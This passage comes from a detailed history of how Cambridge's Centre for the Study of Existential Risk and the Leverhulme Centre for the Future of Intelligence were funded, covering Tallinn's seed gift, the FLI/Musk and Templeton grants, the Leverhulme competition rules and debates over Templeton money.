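| New commitment | £50,000 a year, expected for three years | Part of the cost of a postdoc |

If all the annual payments arrived, CSER would have raised a total of £234,000, some of which it had already spent. This was between 12 and 16 per cent of the £1.5–2 million it needed for its proposed three-year pilot.

CSER could not yet afford even one postdoc. It was short by £20,000 a year, or £60,000 over three years, the same amount Tallinn had given at the start. CSER could perhaps have covered the shortfall for a year or two from what remained of his gift, but that would have left less to spend on raising the other £1.5 million.

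Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted to use small donations to hire an assistant project manager for a year, at £25,000–35,000, because he and Price were getting more opportunities than they had time for. Another £10,000–20,000 a year would pay for more workshops, meetings and travel. With the first year's shortfall on the postdoc, the total came to £55,000–75,000.

He was less enthusiastic about hiring only one postdoc. He told Beckstead that a lone researcher would not be much of a test of the project, and that CSER needed a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs to get started. If each of the three cost about £70,000 a year, as the single postdoc would have, the £234,000 would have paid for them for roughly thirteen months, even if none of it had already been spent. Finding a director was less urgent, because Price could probably do the job for the first three years while CSER looked for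 someone to take over.

### How small gifts could attract a larger one

The £50,000 a year was more useful than it looks, because it might also count towards a grant from the foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project. (Ó hÉigeartaigh did not name this foundation, or say whether it was the one that would receive CSER's £1.5 million application.)

With £50,000 a year alone, CSER could not hire the postdoc. But if that money counted as CSER's half of a joint project, the foundation would match it, which would pay for the postdoc and leave £30,000 a year for workshops, travel or administration. If another donor gave the missing £20,000 a year, CSER could put in £70,000, and the foundation's match would bring the total to £140,000, enough for two postdocs.

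This is why Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the small donations could both pay the postdoc's salary and form part of CSER's contribution, since the postdoc would work on the larger project or closely with it. That gave him a good argument to use with donors and gave the foundation some evidence that other people were willing to pay.

It would not have paid for the whole pilot. Spread evenly over three years, £1.5 million comes to £500,000 a year. CSER's half of the first year would have been £250,000, slightly more than everything it had received or been promised up to 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh would therefore have needed either a much smaller project or several more donors. He was counting on a successful pilot to bring in more money, because others had indicated to him that smaller grants and donations would probably follow once somebody had paid for it.

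James Martin's matching scheme at Oxford had started with a large sum. CSER's donors were instead giving tens of thousands of pounds, hoping that a foundation would contribute later. Until one did, their gifts could pay for meetings and grant applications, but very little research.

### What Tallinn expected

When a Popular Science reporter joined Tallinn at a CSER conference in Cambridge, the centre had about twenty researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI. The reporter thought Tallinn saw the other subjects mostly as a way to make the threat from AI look legitimate. "Those are really just gateway drugs," Tallinn said. He hoped people would come to CSER worried about something more widely accepted, such as climate change, and stay because of superintelligent AI. When another dinner guest tried to talk about the news, he replied, "I am not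 interested in near-term risks."

These remarks are an expectation that a donor voiced about six years after the launch. They are no evidence of a condition on the gift. They do fit what he had been saying since 2011, in the taxi and in his Cambridge lecture, so he had probably hoped for something similar from the beginning. (He also had money in the industry: Fortune (2020) reported that he had been an early investor in Faculty, a London AI company.)

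CSER's stated purpose went beyond AI. The founders' 2012 statement listed AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology and the possible extreme effects of climate change, without ranking them. Price explained in his New York Times essay that they had chosen risks that were "our fault", because natural ones such as asteroids were better studied and probably smaller. He also mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who most feared deadly designed bacteria and found the danger from AI rather far-fetched. Someone with those views could have worked happily at CSER as Price described it, and would hardly have seen bacteria as secondary to AI.

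CSER's broad scope came largely from Rees. Hebden writes that the centre took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate attempts to alter the climate) under Rees's influence. Price also had a practical reason for keeping the scope broad. He told Sergay that CSER concentrated on new technologies, with "a belt of related things" around them. He thought sharp boundaries would cut across the interests of the researchers he wanted to attract, and he saw no point in making them stop whenever a risk was catastrophic but unlikely to cause human extinction.

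Much of CSER's early activity had little to do with AI. In October 2013 the German government's scientific attaché contacted CSER, which led to a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014 and then to two workshops, one on managing risks in biotechnology and one on research into how flu spreads. CSER's monthly seminar began in early 2015 with a debate about experiments that make bird flu easier to transmit. Price remarked that CSER's European contacts seemed particularly interested in biological risks.

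It is hard to tell from outside whether Tallinn's hopes affected the work, because a centre that used other subjects to draw people in would look much the same as one that studied them for their own sake. If he wanted to draw people in, he had every reason to support the bird flu seminar, and Rees had every reason to support it for its own sake. The two men could agree for years about what CSER should do while having different reasons.

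AI's prominence in 2012 is equally hard to attribute to the donor. Most of the university's announcement and most of Price's essay were about intelligent machines, but Price had become interested in the whole subject through AI. He wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he still saw no good reason to be confident that humanity would come through the arrival of such machines in reasonable shape. Journalists needed even less encouragement to focus on AI, since robots made a better headline than geoengineering.

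Keeping Tallinn's share of the funding small could also help CSER's reputation. When the reader asked why the organisers did not pay for CSER themselves, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were not rich enough and that Tallinn was already supporting MIRI, FHI and other groups. He added that an organisation with outside money, especially from respected academic funders, "probably looks more reputable" than one funded mainly by its own organisers.

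The argument was convenient for him, because he was defending CSER's need to raise money, but it was also a good one. It suited Tallinn, who told Popular Science that he had come to the Cambridge conference because he wanted academics to take AI safety seriously. Academics could easily have dismissed a centre that depended on the man who was most worried about AI. An ERC grant, unlike a larger gift from Tallinn, would have shown that independent reviewers thought the subject deserved study.

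Waiting for outside money delayed CSER's research. If the ERC had supported it, CSER could have hired a research team in the spring of 2014. Instead, it did not get a grant for a programme roughly the size of its planned pilot until October 2015, when the $2.7 million award listed in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* began.

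## 2015: The Musk and Templeton grants that paid for CSER's first researchers

In 2014, while CSER was still looking for its first research grant, Tallinn helped start FLI, a volunteer-run institute with the physicist Max Tegmark as its president. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first task is to accelerate, but somebody has to think about steering once it picks up speed.

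In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, attended the conference and then promised FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

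Musk's $10 million gift was about nine times what MIRI or FHI spent in a year. He was already an adviser to CSER (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme on safe and beneficial* (2015)), and one of CSER's founders had helped to set up the organisation that received the money. But CSER still had to compete for a share of it.

### How FLI turned one gift into 37 awards

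The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to give away about $6 million in a first round and keep the other $4 million for the areas that proved most promising. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million. A project could be in computer science, law, economics, ethics or education, as long as it aimed to make AI safer or more beneficial and not just more capable. A centre had to work on AI policy, which included forecasting how AI would develop.

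Applicants first sent a summary, a short budget and a CV by 1 March. A project summary could be as short as 300 words. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May, with a limit of 15 pages for projects and 20 for centres. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, less than six months after Musk's promise, whereas CSER had waited most of 2013 for the European Research Council to reject an application.

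FLI asked reviewers to judge the expected benefit per dollar, and to favour research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. Reviewers could back a project that would probably fail, as long as success would be important enough. FLI also wanted work that other funders would not pay for, which helped CSER because it was hard to fund elsewhere. FLI warned that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the US National Science Foundation.

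FLI recommended the grants, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on somebody else's advice. The foundation dealt mostly with the universities' grants offices, while the researchers reported to FLI once a year.

Musk's money came with two restrictions, which Open Philanthropy described when explaining its own contribution. The first round could not cost him more than $6 million, and FLI had to spend that evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. The second restriction was hard to meet because all the projects were due to start at about the same time and some needed only one or two years. Each one-year project drew on the first year's $2 million but left some of the later years' money without a project to fund. Open Philanthropy suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period,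 and many of them agreed.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals. That brought the total to about $7.2 million for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy's staff read applications, talked to applicants and attended the final panel meeting, and they describe no role for Musk in choosing the winners. The two known restrictions on his gift concerned how much FLI could spend and when. He said the money was for keeping AI beneficial, which left FLI and its reviewers to choose the research.

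Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions but had some complaints, probably mild ones because FLI staff reviewed the account before publication. It found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimate had led it to expect. FLI had also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because so much paperwork might bring in so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI.

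Some applicants were also unsure how to handle FLI's 15 per cent limit on overheads. In Cambridge's 2019 example of full economic cost, charges for buildings and central services came to about 94 per cent of direct costs such as staff and travel. A university that accepted FLI's terms had to cover most of those charges from other sources.

The field was so small that applicants and organisers often knew each other. Daniel Dewey of FHI was "highly involved" in helping FLI run the competition, according to a later progress report by Open Philanthropy. FHI led the bid that won the largest award. This does not show that Dewey affected the result, since outside experts reviewed the proposals. Open Philanthropy also saw no undue preference for the existing AI safety groups, although it was not fully independent, having hired Dewey by the time of the report.

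### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The largest award went to FHI and CSER for a joint Strategic AI Research Centre. FLI recommended $1.5 million, the most it had offered for a centre, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) put this at £1 million. The grant was about a fifth of all the money awarded, and nearly all of what FLI had expected to spend on policy.

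The applicants proposed to develop policies that governments, companies and others could use to reduce the risks of advanced AI and increase its benefits. They would focus on the long term and on the strategic effects of AI that surpasses people in most areas. In their summary, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), they argued that policy on nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often come only after the technology. They added that safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start well before advanced AI was feasible.

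Bostrom directed the centre, which CSER described as a collaboration that he and Ó hÉigeartaigh led (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015)). Most of the posts seem to have been in Oxford. In December 2015 FHI advertised three research fellowships at the centre (Conn's *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (2015)). One was for technical research on controlling AI, one for policy, and one for strategy, which included judging whether future technologies might affect AI's development.

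Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CSER planned to hire one AI policy postdoc the following spring. He did not say which grant would pay for the post, but it was probably the joint award. At FHI's 2014 rate of £77,000 a year per researcher, including support costs, three researchers in Oxford and one in Cambridge would have cost £924,000 over three years, close to the whole award.

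The centre interpreted its purpose fairly loosely. The proposal was about policy, but one of the three Oxford fellowships was technical, and so was one of the first papers, on AI agents that people can safely interrupt. Other early work fitted the proposal more closely, such as Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development and Toby Ord's draft on lessons from the atomic bomb. In Kumar's 2016 list of continuing projects, the only item credited to Cambridge was setting up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had its own, much larger grant. The Oxford side grew into the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom ran with the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

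### CSER's first three researchers

CSER had started recruiting before it won any of Musk's money. In March 2015 it advertised for up to four postdocs to work on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". Three parts of the project were ready to begin, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *New research vacancies at CSER* (2015):

- the ethics of extreme risks and how to weigh them against other problems, with Partha Dasgupta;
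- horizon-scanning, meaning systematic attempts to spot new risks early, with William Sutherland;
- responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy.

Applicants could also suggest their own projects. CSER hired three people. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, who worked on logic and decision theory, came from Columbia University in October. Bonnie Wintle was due to arrive from an Australian biosecurity centre in February 2016 to lead the horizon-scanning.

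Neither Musk nor TWCF seems to have paid for these appointments at first. FLI announced its awards more than three months after CSER's advertisement, and TWCF's grant began in October, after Avin had started. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the project as a separate grant of £0.8 million from unnamed "combined funding sources". The donor who had promised £50,000 a year in 2014 may have been one of them. The project was to last two years, according to CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher* notice, so the first three researchers had less security than the people who followed them on TWCF's money.

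### TWCF's first grant

TWCF gave Cambridge $2,744,668 for "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", a project directed by Price that ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists the grant as £1.8 million, which matches the exchange rate at the time. The CV, which dates from after the FLI award, also lists £0.3 million for work on technological risk and the global environment. Excluding the joint centre with Oxford, TWCF was providing about 62 per cent of CSER's £2.9 million in grants.

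According to the project description published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, new technologies might put the power to do catastrophic harm into very few hands, and AI might take that power "out of our hands altogether". Scientists had given such risks little serious attention, so nobody knew how large they were. Price's team proposed to start with a preliminary model of what studying and managing these risks would require, try out parts of it, and revise it based on what worked.

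The team also promised scientific papers, best practices for reducing the risks, and a much larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem. The description gives no target number of papers and no test of whether the community had grown enough. It ends with the hope that the project would "substantially reduce" the chance of humanity wiping itself out, which nobody could have checked in 2018. CSER called this its flagship project and hypothesised that studying the risks together in one centre, with close links to policymakers and technologists, would produce new insights (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk). That is also hard to test without a second centre that works differently to compare it with.

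The posts were much more specific. In October 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised four:

- A researcher on evaluating extreme risks would look at the limits of cost-benefit analysis, the moral claims of future generations, and how to treat a tiny chance of an enormous loss.
- A researcher on the culture of science would ask whether scientists' usual habits suit the long-term management of extreme risks, and whether "tweaking" them would help.
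- A researcher on responsible innovation would study how to make people who develop new technologies more aware of risk without discouraging them from innovating.
- An academic project manager would coordinate the research, help to raise money and deal with companies and policymakers.

In the first round, CSER had invited applicants to bring their own ideas. This time it had particular jobs to fill, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in a notice asking the effective altruism community to spread the word (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk). He considered the project manager's job CSER's biggest bottleneck. By then he had left FHI to become CSER's full-time executive director, and Price had funding to spend half his time as academic director. CSER hoped to have nine or ten postdocs within about a year.

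In practice, CSER did not keep the two projects clearly separate. Its page on the TWCF project includes papers by Wintle, Liu and Avin from the first round. It is hard to say exactly what TWCF's $2.7 million paid for, because another funder may have paid some of the listed researchers.

### Was this the application of April 2014?

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not name the foundation when he told Beckstead about CSER's £1.5 million application, but several things suggest it was TWCF. CSER wanted the money for a three-year "pilot phase". TWCF's grant lasted three years, and TWCF later called the project a pilot. The 2014 plan included a full-time director and four postdocs. By late 2015 CSER had a full-time director and four new posts to fill, although it did not say which grant paid the director.

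The difference between the sums is also smaller in dollars, the currency in which TWCF makes its awards. At the rate Beckstead used, £1.5 million was about $2.5 million, so the award was roughly 10 per cent larger in dollars but 20 per cent larger in pounds, because the pound had fallen in the meantime.

On the other hand, CSER expected a decision in November 2014, and the TWCF project began eleven months later. That could be an ordinary delay, but CSER was also exploring several other academic and philanthropic sources of funding. Two subjects from its March 2015 advertisement, evaluating extreme risks and responsible innovation, reappeared in the TWCF posts, which shows that CSER was using one research plan for more than one funder. A match between the 2014 plan and the TWCF project is therefore weaker evidence that the application went to TWCF. It probably did, but neither CSER nor the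 foundation has published anything that proves it.

It is also unclear whether TWCF was the foundation that typically paid half of a project, and so whether CSER had to find matching funds. TWCF's description of the grant doesn't mention a matching requirement, though a short public summary might well leave it out. If TWCF had paid only half of the whole project, CSER would have needed another £1.8 million. Its other grants came to £1.1 million, and its share of the joint award with Oxford was probably too small to close the gap. But Ó hÉigeartaigh had talked about matching only the first year's cost, which the £0.8 million project he called "complementary" could have covered. A matching condition for the first year therefore remains possible, though there is no evidence of one.

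### The second grant

The first grant ended in September 2018, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's next one, *A Science of Global Risk*, began fourteen months later. Rees is listed as the director this time.

| | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | A Science of Global Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $2,744,668 | $1,606,435 |
| Dates | October 2015 to September 2018 | December 2019 to November 2022 |
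| Director | Huw Price | Martin Rees |
| Main examples of risk | AI and biotechnology | Pandemics, biodiversity loss, malicious use of AI |
| Promised results | A model for managing risks, papers, best practices, a larger community | Forecasting tools, policy proposals, papers, reports, two books, media work |

The second grant was 41 per cent smaller in dollars. (The fall in pounds was nearer a third, because the pound had lost value again after 2016.)

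The subject also broadened, from technologies that might end humanity in the first project to "global risks" in the second. TWCF defined these as risks that no single region or industry could contain. They included climate change and nuclear war, and the project was to study how such risks affect each other. The description still included AI, but its example was people misusing it. It no longer mentioned machines escaping human control, the possibility that had worried Tallinn since 2007.

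This more likely came from Rees than from the foundation. He had argued for studying a wide range of risks since CSER began, and he now led the project. COVID-19 cannot have been the reason for putting pandemics first, because the project started in December 2019.

The new project also focused more on who would use the research. Its three strands were forecasting and modelling, designing policies that governments could adopt, and building up a group of users in government, industry and civil society. CSER's first appointments fitted the second and third strands. Clarissa Rios Rojas was to work on public policy, and Lara Mani, who had developed video games to teach people about volcanoes in the Caribbean, was to study how best to communicate risks. The third recruit, Catherine Richards, became a part-time research assistant to Rees (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk). Later work listed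 under the project covers volcanic eruptions, food supplies and public health as well as AI (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk).

TWCF's description of the second grant does not mention matching funds either, but the grant may have helped CSER meet another funder's condition. In March 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, which makes grants within Cambridge, agreed to pay £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries. It usually asks recipients to find matching money, mostly from outside the university (Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018)). CSER later said it had found matching funds from philanthropists and foundations, but did not name them.

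TWCF's two grants to CSER add up to $4,351,103. The foundation also funded Global AI Narratives, a CFI project that studies the stories different cultures tell about AI. The University of Cambridge Faculty of English announced the funding as "a major research grant" to Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, working with Stephen Cave and Beth Singler. The amount is uncertain, so TWCF's total for the two Cambridge centres is known only to exceed $4.35 million.

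### Why some scientists object to Templeton money

Sir John Templeton hoped that scientific methods could bring progress in religion as they had in medicine or physics. His foundations have funded much ordinary science, but also work on God, prayer and spiritual meaning. TWCF still supports both. It has funded Oxford theologians to explore what quantum science implies for "human meaning and purpose" (University of Oxford's *Major grant will allow theologians to explore the impact of quantum science*) and given $1.19 million to a centre that studies different forms of intelligence (University of St Andrews' *Funding success for the Global Centre for Diverse Intelligences* (2025)).

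Critics object to the mixture because they think the foundations use respectable science to make religion look like another branch of serious inquiry. They have mostly criticized the John Templeton Foundation, a larger sister foundation of TWCF, and the Templeton Prize, which at that time rewarded people for "affirming life's spiritual dimension".

Rees won the £1 million Templeton Prize in April 2011, a few months before Price met Tallinn in the taxi. He went to church but had no religious belief, and he saw no need for scientists to quarrel with believers. The biologist Richard Dawkins had already called him a "compliant quisling" for his tolerance of religion. Another biologist, Jerry Coyne, attacked the award in the Guardian, arguing that Templeton was spending its fortune to blur the line between science and faith. To anyone who agrees with Coyne, Rees's lack of belief makes the award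 worse, because a former president of the Royal Society with no religious motive is exactly the kind of scientist whose name would help Templeton do this.

Defenders reply that Templeton does not attach instructions to its grants. Michael Shermer, the editor of Skeptic magazine and a critic of religion, told Nature in 2011 that the John Templeton Foundation had never pressed him to take a particular position when he edited a series of essays for it. Many of its grants have gone to nonreligious scientists for research they would have wanted to do anyway.

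The physicist Sean Carroll made a more careful objection in Slate in 2013, when he explained why he would not take the foundation's money. He thought that respected scientists who accepted its grants were lending their reputations to the idea that science and religion are two routes to the same truth. He was not worried that the foundation would corrupt anyone's results.

Nothing in the CSER grants suggests that TWCF steered the research towards religion. It classed both projects under "Other Charitable Purposes". Their stated aims are secular, and so are the papers listed under them, on subjects such as patents in biotechnology, probabilities in decision-making and new developments in biological engineering. A suspicious reader might pick out the post on the culture of science, which began from the idea that science is in some ways badly suited to managing extreme risks. But the advertisement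 was about precaution, the cost of mistaken conclusions and the value of pursuing several theories at once, all standard topics in the philosophy of science. (The public descriptions are summaries, and the full agreements may contain terms that they leave out, though a religious condition would be hard to reconcile with the work that followed.)

Carroll's objection is harder to answer by reading the research, because it would apply even if every paper were excellent and had nothing to do with religion. TWCF has publicised its connection with CSER in a video about the first project and a podcast with Rees and two colleagues about the second. Most funders do the same, and anyone who doesn't object to Templeton's wider aims will see little harm in it. CSER wanted respectability too, and a three-year grant to Cambridge from a large foundation helped considerably.

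## 2015 to 2016: The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015, two months after TWCF's first grant to CSER began, the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which would be devoted entirely to AI. This was more than three times the research grants that CSER held in its own name, and about 167 times Tallinn's seed gift. The University of Cambridge called the award "unprecedented". The Trust had invited bids for research centres on any subject outside medicine, and CFI was one of four winners.

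### An open competition

The Trust announced the competition on 10 December 2014, offering each centre up to £10 million over ten years. In its January newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) asked for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could transform how people understood a topic that mattered to contemporary societies. It expected applicants to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations, and did not mind if the research was somewhat risky. It did not promise a second round but hoped enough academics would be interested to make the competition regular.

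The £10 million was far more than the Trust usually offered one team. Gordon Marshall, the sociologist who ran the Trust, had described its grants in a talk at the University of Kent, which a research officer there wrote up in *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013). Marshall said that applicants chose the subject for 96 per cent of the Trust's awards. The exceptions were programme grants of up to £1.75 million, for which the trustees chose the area. A research centre could get nearly six times as much and still choose its own subject.

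Marshall called the Trust a "small peer review shop off Fleet Street". It had 14 staff and received about 4,000 applications a year, yet he said it did not "manage demand" as many of the research councils had to. In the new competition, however, each UK university could lead only one bid, so the universities had to do the first round of selection for the Trust.

At Kent this job fell to the research officer, who described it in *Picking Winners* (2015). Academics had a month and a half to submit a three-page proposal. The Trust's guidelines gave little detail and were hard to satisfy. A centre had to be so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world, but the plan also had to be "realistic". When someone asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the officer phoned the Trust. Its staff were puzzled by the question and said they meant something out of the ordinary that would change how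 people think and work.

Ten groups applied. A panel from across the faculties had to compare "apples and pears" and guess which application the Trust would like best. The officer then wrote to congratulate one group and commiserate with the other nine. The officer resented having to do the funder's work but was pleased that the contest had started ten new collaborations.

Price's proposal must have won a similar contest at Cambridge, unless it had no rivals there. By choosing it, Cambridge gave up the chance to lead a bid on any other subject, so the university had to back the proposal before the Trust could consider it. Oxford and Imperial College London risked much less, because the limit applied only to the lead university. They could join Cambridge's bid and still each lead one of their own.

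The chosen proposals then went to the Trust. In later rounds, universities first sent it an outline. They could do this from September 2017 to January 2018 in the second round, and from February to June 2024 in the fourth, which the Trust decided in March 2025. First-round applicants may have followed the same steps somewhat faster, since the whole competition took about a year. Marshall had explained at Kent that the trustees took advice from reviewers and a small group of academics but made the final decision themselves.

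The competition became regular. The Trust had ten centres by 2023 (Leverhulme Trust, 2023) and chose three more in 2025. Another round opens in February 2027, and universities now prepare thoroughly for these rounds. According to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, Glasgow began choosing its bid in August 2026, ten months before outlines are due. Its academics must consult a research office, send an expression of interest and write a full internal application before a panel picks one bid.

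### The four winners

The Trust's board made the first awards at its last meeting of 2015, where it gave out £70 million in all. Up to £40 million of that went to the four centres, which the Leverhulme Trust (2016) introduced in its next January newsletter:

| Leverhulme Centre for | University and director | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, Huw Price | A new research field on the long-term impacts of AI |
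| Forensic Science | Dundee, Sue Black | Overcoming inertia in forensic science |
| Functional Materials Design | Liverpool, Andrew Cooper | Designing materials at the atomic scale |
| Climate Change Mitigation | Sheffield, David Beerling | Tackling global climate change |

Imperial College was a partner in two of the Leverhulme centres, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Liverpool's centre for new materials. Innovate UK Business Connect's *£10M Awarded for Leverhulme Centre in New Materials* (2015) lists it among Liverpool's collaborators.

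Price was the only philosopher among the four directors. When the Trust opened its second round, it hoped for bids that made more authentic use of the social sciences and humanities, because many first-round applicants had framed their proposals mainly in terms of the physical and life sciences. A philosopher's bid, written with help from a humanities centre, may therefore have stood out in 2015. That can't have been decisive, though, because the other three winners were much closer to the usual pattern.

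### What the money could buy

The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gives the fullest account of the rules, but it covers the second round. The Trust's January 2015 newsletter gives only the sum, the length of the grant, the limit on bids and the kind of research the Trust wanted. Research Professional News reported in 2024 that the fourth round would run along "markedly similar lines" to the earlier ones. The 2018 rules are therefore probably a fair guide to CFI's, although Cambridge's agreement with the Trust may have differed in places.

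Under the 2018 rules, at least 75 per cent of the budget had to go on research staff, which included research assistants, postgraduate students and replacement teachers for academics working on the centre. The rest could pay for travel, materials, and technical or computing support. A centre with £1 million a year therefore had to spend at least £750,000 on these people. Ten postdocs at FHI's basic 2014 rate would have cost £550,000, leaving about £200,000 for students and replacement teaching.

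The Trust did not pay overheads or full economic costs, which it said in 2018 it was not permitted to fund. It required the host university to provide offices and any other support the centre needed. These terms were stricter than FLI's, which allowed 15 per cent for overheads. If direct costs were 44 per cent of the total, as in Cambridge's 2019 example, £10 million of direct spending would have put the full cost at about £23 million. This estimate is very rough for a centre spread over four universities. In Britain, the government's charity support fund would have covered some of the difference.

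Much of the remaining cost was senior academics' time. Applicants for the Trust's ordinary project grants could not claim their own salaries, only the cost of replacing their teaching, according to Bournemouth University's *The Leverhulme Trust project grant advice* (2016). The 2018 list of permitted costs for centres also includes replacement teaching but not professors' salaries.

The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) sets out what these terms mean for a host university. It was written before the Trust had issued guidance for 2027 and assumes that the terms will stay the same. Glasgow expects the Trust to pay for cover for up to a third of a leading academic's time for three years. It expects the director to need much more time than that over the full ten years, at the university's expense, and senior colleagues without a leadership role to get no teaching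 cover.

Glasgow also advises departments to offer extras, because past winners had shown their commitment this way. It suggests one free studentship for every £1 million of funding, fee waivers for international students and cheaper use of facilities. At that rate, a £10 million centre would need ten studentships. The Trust may never have demanded these extras in writing, but a university competing for £10 million has a strong reason to offer them.

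Inflation was another cost. In May 2015 the Leverhulme Trust (2015) told applicants to its schemes to leave future pay awards out of their budgets. It would try to cover the increases later, "subject to any maximum grant value". A centre that already had the £10 million maximum presumably had to pay for them itself. If costs rose by 3 per cent a year, £1 million in the tenth year would buy only what £770,000 had bought in the first.

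### Duplication, review and renewal

The ban on duplicating other centres could have caused trouble for a bid on AI. The Kent officer understood the first-round guidelines to rule out any subject that already had an equivalent centre. The 2018 version only barred a centre from duplicating work "at a comparable scale" in other university or research council centres. Smith (2017) reported that applicants also had to show they could add a great deal to what a smaller project would achieve. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice to data scientists at Cambridge about the 2024 round, repeats the rule on duplication.

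FHI had been working on the future of AI for years. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes FHI as the world's largest research institute working on responses to the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. FHI was a partner in the bid, and CFI would study a much wider range of questions, so Price's team had good answers if a reviewer asked why Britain needed another institute.

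The rule also let the Leverhulme Trust choose other centres that study AI. In March 2025, while CFI still had its grant, the Trust chose three centres, one of which studies the interactions between human life and AI.

The 2018 rules also provided for "an appropriate mid-grant review". Oxford's summary does not give the criteria or the penalty for failing, and it is unclear whether CFI's grant had the same condition. Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the award simply as ten years of funding. If the Trust planned a review, the second half of the money was a little less certain than he made it sound.

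The Trust said in 2018 that it would "not normally" give follow-on grants after a centre's ten years of funding, and that keeping the centre open would be up to the grant holder or the university. It encouraged centres to look for other funders while they still had its money. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have expected something like this in 2015, because he was already planning to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant.

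### Why CFI was separate from CSER

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the bid at CSER with CRASSH, the humanities centre that had hosted CSER since 2013. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, published by Trinity College, Cambridge, says both played "pivotal roles". Price said that a proposal across four universities and so many disciplines could not have happened without CRASSH.

Price and Bostrom had failed to win a large grant together from the European Research Council in 2013. This time they proposed to study only one technology, AI, and two prominent AI researchers joined them: Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge. They could also cite the research agenda from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, held a few weeks after the Trust announced its competition. This probably made the bid look less speculative than the one in 2013, though the two funders also wanted different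 things.

Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that CFI would be a separate centre with a broader remit, rather than an expansion of CSER's work on AI, which concentrated on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. CFI would keep the safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term "at its core", but would also take on some near-term problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It would study the philosophical and practical questions that greater-than-human intelligence might raise this century, whether its effects were good or bad. He also mentioned different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology.

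Much of this would have been out of place at CSER, which studies existential risk, because it concerned the benefits of AI or harms that don't threaten humanity's survival, such as an armed drone killing the wrong people.

The competition gave the applicants other reasons to start a new centre, which they did not mention. Marshall had warned academics at Kent that the Trust did not pay for "empire building", and a bid to enlarge CSER might have looked like that. By 2018 the Trust also required every winner to call itself a "Leverhulme Centre for" its subject, as all four first-round winners did. CSER could hardly have taken such a name, because it had other funders and also studied pandemics.

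The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and CFI were formally separate but had many people in common. Price was academic director of both, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER after helping to write the bid for CFI. CSER expected to collaborate extensively with CFI and with the joint AI centre that Musk's gift had paid for. CFI's grant was for AI, so CSER still had to raise its own funds for research on biotechnology or climate change.

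### Four universities and about ten postdocs

Cambridge led the centre and provided its main premises. Price was the director, and Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, was his deputy. Each partner university, or "spoke", had a lead: Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial and Russell at Berkeley. Three of the five were AI researchers and two were philosophers.

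The universities did not announce how they would divide the £10 million. Bostrom said it would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research, so he evidently expected a useful share. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdocs, in several disciplines, at the four universities "and elsewhere". An even split would have given each university only two or three.

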